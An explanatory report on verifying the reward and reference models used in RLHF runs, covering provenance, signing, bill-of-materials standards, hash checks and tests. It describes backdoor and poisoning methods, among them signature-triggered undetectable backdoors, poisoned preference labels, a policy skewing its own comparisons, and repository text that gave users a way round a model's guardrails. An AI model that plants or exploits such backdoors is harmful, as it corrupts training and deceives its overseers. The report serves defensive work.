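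The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The overlay project changed its name because of the same order, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project's most recent draft, from January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as systems that assess credit applications.

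The developer overlay could matter most for RLHF. SP 800-53 already has controls for checking software integrity, and the overlay could specify that they apply to a reward model each time a run loads it. NIST has only proposed the overlay, so a team can't rely on it yet.

### Provenance for a reward model and a training run

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open framework from the software industry, offers a more precise format called build provenance, which records how a build system made a file. Each record is an in-toto statement that the build system can sign.

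A training job can count as a build. The table shows how two such records might describe the example reward model and the RLHF run that uses it, again with invented hashes.

| Part of the record | Reward model | RLHF run |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 52d80b | trained policy f6a813 |
| Type of build | reward model training | RLOO |
| External parameters | training settings | hash of the run manifest |
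| Inputs | fine-tuned model 9c41e7, comparisons 8ad3f0 | model 9c41e7, model 52d80b, prompts c3f915 |
| Builder | company training platform | company training platform |

An investigator can start from the trained policy, find reward model 52d80b among its inputs, and use the other record to find the comparisons that reward model was trained on. If the comparisons turn out to be poisoned, the investigator can use the same records to identify every policy that depended on those comparisons.

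The record does not show that 52d80b was the right reward model to use. If the run loads July's reward model, a90c15, by mistake, the platform lists a90c15 as an input and signs the record. That record is valid and accurate even though the run used the wrong model, so somebody has to compare the listed inputs with the approved ones. Because the platform writes the record when the job finishes, the comparison can block a release but can't prevent the wasted computing time.

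Another gap in SLSA is that the list of inputs may be incomplete. Even at Build Level 3, the strictest level in version 1.0, the platform only has to make its best effort to list every input. The external parameters must be complete, however, so an RLHF team should make the run manifest's hash one of them, as in the table. The record will then always identify the approved combination of models, but the launcher still has to confirm that the run used that combination.

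The input list also has no standard way to show each model's role. Model 9c41e7 appears once, even though it is both the base policy and the reference policy. A run with no reference policy would have the same list. A team can add role labels, but SLSA does not define "reward model" or "reference policy", so another company's software would not be able to check them.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The two most common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models and datasets.

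The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated their recommended minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that the new list includes a hash for each component, the method used to compute it, and the SBOM author's signature. An SBOM should now also cover components of components, at every level, and distinguish information its author lacks from information its author is withholding.

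These additions make an SBOM more useful for integrity checks and weaken the common criticism that SBOMs describe a model's lineage but offer no cryptographic way to verify it. If an SBOM lists 52d80b as a component, anyone with the file can check its hash.

A reward model may not count as a component, because a company that ships the trained policy does not ship the reward model, just as a company that sells a program usually doesn't include the compiler. An SBOM could therefore list everything in the finished product and still leave out the reward model and the reference policy. CycloneDX has a section for describing how something was made, and SPDX 3.0 has a build profile, so a company can list both models in either format if it chooses to.

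CISA's minimum elements apply to AI systems but contain no AI-specific fields. ExecutiveGov notes that for those fields, the document refers to separate guidance that CISA issued with the G7's cybersecurity working group in May 2026.

### CoSAI's paper on signing

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under OASIS, a standards organisation. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format and divides signed claims about a model into three categories:

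- an integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash;
- a provenance claim states that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs;
- a property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

All three types of claim can apply to RLHF. The reward team could make an integrity claim about 52d80b, and the training platform could make a provenance claim that RLOO produced f6a813 from 9c41e7 and 52d80b. A team could also make a property claim that it has approved 52d80b as a reward model. CoSAI doesn't give this example, but its format allows it.

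A signed claim can still be false. If one turns out to be, CoSAI's remedy is to trust its author less in future. That may work between companies that deal with each other for years, but it does little to help a team that has just finished a month-long run with a bad reward model.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a single object. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and other dependencies it came from. At the third, the organisation records structured information about how it developed the model and applies automatic rules to it.

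The harmfulness classifier that an engineer entered in the manifest as the reward model would pass a first-level check, because its signature is authentic. At the second level, the trained policy's lineage would include the classifier, so an investigator could find the mistake later. Only the third level could prevent the mistake, and only if the rules require the model to be approved for the role it fills.

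CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible and users to verify it as late as possible, ideally just before loading it from disk into memory. This timing suits RLHF well. CoSAI also treats anyone who makes a new model from an existing one as both a user and a producer, so an RLHF team would verify the models it loads and sign the policy it produces.

Signing doesn't stop a malicious distributor from supplying an older version of a model that has its own valid signature. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it says signing completely eliminates the risk that such a distributor could alter a model.

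CoSAI's governing board approved the paper on 29 September 2025, but OASIS classes it as a "Non-Standards Track" document, so it offers advice and sets no formal requirements. Its editors include employees of Google and NVIDIA, and an Anthropic employee co-chaired CoSAI's technical steering committee, but this does not commit those companies to checking their own training runs as the paper describes.

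### An individual's proposal to the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal to it, and Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to its answers. Each record includes the hash of the one before:

1. The developer hashes the training documents and signs the result.
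2. The developer signs the finished weights and refers to the training data record.
3. If someone quantises the model, they sign a record that links the copy to the original weights.
4. The operator signs a record that links a deployed model to a signing key.
5. The deployed model's software uses that key to sign each answer.

The second step goes straight from the training data to the finished weights. The example record has an identifier for the training run but no entry for a reward model or reference policy. Two runs on the same data with different reward models could therefore both produce valid chains, even if one policy was trained on reversed scores.

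The last two steps could be more useful for RLHF than the first two, although Sharif designed them for customers of AI services. A scoring server could sign each score together with the hashes of its reward model and the answer it scored, instead of only reporting the model's hash. The deployment record also has a field for hardware attestation, which a team would still need if it did not trust the server's operator.

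The record for quantised copies includes a hash of the quantising program and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting a copy if the errors exceed a set threshold. This check could miss small targeted edits like the one Liu and Tsai made. The example record also has no entry for the calibration file.

The proposal has no official standing. It is an individual's first draft, dated 31 March 2026, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless Sharif renewed it. The IETF's standard notice on such drafts says to cite them only as work in progress.

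### Government and EU texts

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends hashes to detect changes to data and digital signatures to authenticate datasets, including those used for RLHF. A team that followed it would sign its comparisons and training prompts, then verify the signatures to detect later tampering. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on data, so it does little to stop someone from replacing a reward model after training.

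The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they make available to others. This would help a team that downloads a reward model from a developer who follows the code, but not with the team's own reward models, which nobody outside the company receives.

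In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to protect those models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can voluntarily use the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

That chapter applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Its security commitment focuses on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The access controls it calls for could also keep intruders away from the reward model. But a reward model is not usually a general-purpose model, and only a broad reading of "adequate" cybersecurity would require a provider to check the reward model's hash before each run. It is even less clear that the chapter covers an authorised engineer accidentally swapping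 models.

### What developers have committed to

Frontier developers' public security commitments also emphasize theft. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, for example, it limited how quickly data could leave its systems, to make weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines security levels by how well they prevent weight theft.

These measures overlap only partly with the ones an RLHF run needs. A limit on outgoing data can hinder an attacker who wants to copy a model, since they have to get a large file out of the company, but not one who wants to change the model's behaviour, since they can write a file without taking any data out. Requiring two people to approve access would help against both, provided the rule covers writing as well as reading.

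NVIDIA's signatures are a more direct commitment to integrity, but they cover the models it publishes in its catalogue. Some of the most detailed public information about internal training inputs comes from accident reports, such as OpenAI's account of the "goblin" reward and Anthropic's disclosure that reward code had access to private reasoning. These reports explain particular failures but don't commit either company to a particular check on the models in its next run.

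### Would following these texts catch a swap?

The last column assumes that a team does what the text recommends and adds nothing of its own.

| Document | Binding or voluntary | Does it reach internal models? | Would it catch a swapped reward model or reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary for private companies | Yes, and it names reward models | Yes if the team compares hashes before loading; a log of changes may not be enough. The reference policy falls under general wording |
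| SLSA provenance | Voluntary | Yes, if the company treats training as a build | Only after the run, if the inputs are complete and someone compares them with the approved ones |
| CISA's SBOM minimum elements | Voluntary guidance | Mainly components of finished software | Unlikely, because the product contains neither model |
| CoSAI's paper | Voluntary, not a standard | Yes | Catches an unsigned or altered file; catches a signed model in the wrong role only if the rules cover roles |
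| Sharif's draft | No official standing | Yes | Not in the training record; signed scores could expose the wrong model on a scoring server |
| *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Yes, for data | No, but it would catch later changes to signed comparisons or prompts |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Yes, but published hashes cover only components shared with others | Possibly for a downloaded reward model or reference policy; unlikely for one made in-house |
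| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on providers of the most capable models | Yes | Not necessarily, since it sets no specific check |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes | May keep intruders out, but unlikely to catch an authorised engineer's mistake |
| Developers' security commitments | Voluntary | Yes | Uncertain, because they concentrate on theft |

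## What can a matching hash not show, and what can testing add?

If a file's hash matches an earlier one, the file contains the same bytes that were hashed then. If the earlier hash comes from an approval record that nobody could alter, those are the approved bytes. (An attacker could defeat this check with a different file that has the same hash, but nobody has published a way to make one for SHA-256.) The match does not show that the approval was wise, that the training data was sound, or that the model's scores will stay sensible once a policy trains against them.

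### Authentic files that give bad results

A hash check can't detect poisoning that came before the approval. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. Comparing a copy of R1 with DeepSeek's own hash would not have revealed this, because the model was already poisoned when DeepSeek released it.

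A dishonest signer can also approve a model they know is faulty. Investigators can use the signature to identify whom to question, but only after somebody has found the fault. A second approver helps if that person tests the model independently instead of relying on the signer's results.

A reward model can be easy to exploit even when nobody has tampered with it. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests reward models on pairs of similar questions with different answers. One pair asks for the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models. For the additive question, the reward model should score "red, green and blue" higher than "cyan, magenta and yellow".

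Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose correctly 53.6% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time. A policy trained against such a model could earn a high score with a fluent answer to the wrong question. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model on examples of this kind and used it for RLHF. Human raters gave the resulting answers a usefulness score of 57.8%, compared with 50.9% for answers from a policy trained with the standard reward model. Current reward models may do much better on this test than those of 2023.

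### When the policy skews its own training data

Teams often collect comparisons of answers generated by their own base policy. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can go wrong even if every file is authentic and every annotator labels honestly. If the policy's best answers share an unwanted habit, annotators who prefer those answers also select for the habit. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learns to reward the habit as well as the quality.

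To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the phrase "can you": accurate, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI", and unhelpful or harmful answers that did not mention it. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison.

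When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the winning answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

The table shows how often answers mentioned "AI" before and after training or selection. In the "best of 16" rows, the policy writes 16 answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

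| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.4% | about 100% |
| DPO | 19.4% | about 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, when "AI" answers are only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best of 16, without a trigger phrase | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, using the skewed comparisons | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, using the skewed comparisons | 11.0% | 15.0% |

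The habit did not spread when both kinds of answer were equally good. The two ordinary models show that skewed comparisons can also affect a policy that didn't write them, though the effect was much smaller.

Switching to an independent, authentic reward model did not solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones, and all four usually scored text without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-16 selection still favoured "AI" answers because this policy's "AI" answers were better. A provenance record could help if it named the policy that wrote the compared answers, because the team could then find every reward model trained on them.

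Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and habit, and left open whether it arises in normal training. Their PPO runs used a β of only 0.001, so the KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to the reference model. But the result for slightly better answers suggests that the quality gap need not be large.

They propose a test that looks for two distinct groups of answers. It works as follows:

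1. Generate 512 answers to each of 200 prompts, more than 100,000 in all.
2. For each prompt, split the answers into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.
3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and use 256 of the answers to find the direction that best separates the two halves.
4. Check whether the other 256 answers form more than one cluster along that direction.

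The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test can also provide a clue to the trigger. It is much less reliable for individual prompts. It found 56% of those that contained the trigger, and only 44% of its flags were correct.

Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%, which appears to be the share of flags that were wrong. If all these figures describe the same 200 prompts, the test wrongly flagged 28 of about 160 ordinary prompts, or 17%. A team could use the test to decide which base policy to examine more closely, but not to rule out problems with one.

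Preventing the problem is harder. Repeated rounds of RLHF with new comparisons eventually suppressed the habit, but the answers improved more slowly. Using two specialised reward models involved a similar trade-off.

### Could tests replace the hash?

An experiment by Entezami and Naseh suggests one reason why a team that tests every reward model thoroughly also needs hashes. Reversing a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons lowered the accuracy of their GPT-2 reward model by only 1.04 percentage points.

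The poisoned model scores 65.61% and the clean model 66.65%, a difference of 1.04 points. An accuracy measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The team would need about 8,200 comparisons to make the drop twice the standard error. It would also need to know the clean model's score, because 65.61% on its own is an unremarkable result for a small reward model.

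A model's behaviour can also change substantially while its average accuracy barely changes. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs of similar questions, the share of correct choices on such pairs rose from 53.6% to 64.2%, but accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. A hash detects any change to the file, including one that alters behaviour only on a narrow topic or in response to a secret trigger.

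### Backdoors that no test can find

Hashes would still be needed even if tests improved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then tells paying customers which digits of the requested amount to change to guarantee approval.

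One of their constructions works on any finished classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If small details of the input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the result the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before. A tester who lacks the private key and can only submit inputs and see results therefore has almost no chance of finding an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

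Testing the model's outputs cannot detect this backdoor, but a hash check would if the team had the original model's hash.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes a second construction that would pass the hash check. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but chooses the random starting numbers so that they conceal a backdoor. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honest model, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof for one type of model assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard to solve. Since there was never a clean version of the model, the team approves the backdoored one and its hash always matches.

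That construction covers only simple networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single-layer network with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained language model does not have. Later work extended undetectable backdoors to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which conceals how a program works but is still far too inefficient for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee, that no algorithm could detect the backdoor with any amount of computing power.

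In RLHF, a backdoor that needs a valid signature would be more useful to an attacker in the base policy than in the reward model. The trained policy would almost never write a valid signature by chance, so a backdoor in the reward model would have no effect unless the attacker also controlled some of the prompts. If the backdoor were in the base policy, the attacker could wait and use it after release. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

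Backdoors are harder to hide when an attacker can only poison labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data, including poisoned preference comparisons. For such an attack to work, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

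The defender must already have examples of the trigger, so this is more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a new model. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who replaces the model's file, because that attacker can edit the weights directly.

### Scores for fixed prompts

Tests are still worth running because they catch faults that leave every file unchanged. For example, a team can store 100 prompts with answers and record the raw score that the approved setup gives each one. The launcher scores them again before every run. Two stored answers are enough to reveal a reversed sign or a missing division, but a larger set can reveal subtler faults. A wrong chat template might barely affect the scores for short exchanges but change those for long conversations, so the set should include both.

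The comparison needs a tolerance because correct setups can give slightly different scores. In BF16, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding alone can move a score of 6 by that much. The team can measure the normal variation by scoring the set several times on the hardware and batch sizes it plans to use. If the largest difference is 0.03, a tolerance of about 0.1 leaves some margin. A reversed sign would change a score of 6 by 12, and a wrong template might change it by only a few tenths, but both changes would exceed the tolerance.

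Passing this test does not show that the reward model is the approved one. If a substitute adds 0.1 to one answer's raw score, the reward rises by 0.025 after the division by 4. At a β of 0.05, this multiplies the answer's odds under the best policy by about 1.6, but at 0.001 it multiplies them by about 72 billion. The test would also miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the stored prompts.

### The KL divergence at step zero

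When the reference policy is a copy of the base policy, the KL divergence should start at zero. A clearly higher value means the two differ. Even when every file's hash is correct, this check would catch the adapter mistake in which the software makes the reference policy by removing the earlier fine-tuning.

If the same code computes both sets of probabilities with the same number format and batches, the result should be zero or very close to it. Different formats need more tolerance. Suppose rounding randomly raises or lowers the logarithm of each token's probability by about 0.01. Over 200 tokens, these errors add up to about 0.14, and averaging over 500 answers reduces that to less than 0.01, so a limit of 0.05 on the average would be reasonable. If the base policy made each token 5% more probable than the reference policy did, the sum for each answer would be about 9.8, far above the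 limit.

The team should compute both sets of probabilities with the training code, since the separate program that generates answers does its arithmetic differently. It should also switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would make two identical models produce different probabilities.

A joint swap, in which the software loads the wrong base policy and copies the reference policy from it, passes this check. To catch it, the team can record the log-probability that the approved base policy gives each stored answer, then recompute these values at start-up and compare. Assuming the same rounding errors, a tolerance of about 0.5 in the log-probability of a 200-token answer would leave enough margin. This test also works when β is zero and the run has no reference policy.

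### Proving how a model was made

A team that gets a reward model from another company may want proof of how that company trained it. The most direct check would be to repeat the training and compare the hashes, but training the same way twice rarely produces identical weights.

One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0. GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software version and the timing.

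RLHF magnifies these differences. A tiny change in one probability can lead the policy to sample a different word, which changes the rest of the answer, its score and the next update. If the run generates answers while training continues, the result also depends on when each answer arrives.

Researchers have exactly repeated the training of small models. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this for a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on different types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer computed at higher precision than necessary and recorded how it rounded certain values, so that a verifier could round them the same way. To repeat an RLHF run, a verifier would also have to reproduce every generated answer or use saved copies.

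A verifier can save compute by repeating only part of the training. Under Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves regular checkpoints and a record of the data. The verifier repeats some of the steps between checkpoints and accepts small differences in the weights. Other researchers soon exploited that tolerance to forge proofs with less compute than training takes. Partial checks can also miss brief tampering. If somebody alters one step in 1,000 and the verifier repeats ten steps chosen at random, the verifier has a 99% chance of missing the change.

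In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways to prove which data a model was trained on. One method checks for memorization, which tends to be stronger for a while on examples the model was recently trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that the trainer claims to have just used, the claim is suspect. Their methods caught the known attacks on Proof-of-Learning in tests on small language models. But even a perfect proof of which comparisons a company used would not show that the annotators had labelled them honestly.

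Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer ran an agreed algorithm correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can use them to hide a backdoor. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together so that no single dishonest server controls the result. This approach works best when the customer has chosen the algorithm and only needs someone to run it, and is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

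Hardware attestation can check a training run without repeating it, and it can also check a scoring server. For a training run, the signed statement would cover the training program and the hashes of its inputs. NVIDIA has sold data-centre GPUs that support attestation since its H100 generation. The customer has to trust the chip maker and the training program. If the program the customer expected had a reversed reward, as OpenAI's did in 2019, the statement would still be valid.

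A team can check whether a finished run used the approved reward model, 52d80b, without repeating any training. It can save a random sample of answers and their raw scores from throughout the run, then score the same answers with 52d80b on a trusted machine. The two sets of scores should agree within the tolerance set for the fixed prompts.
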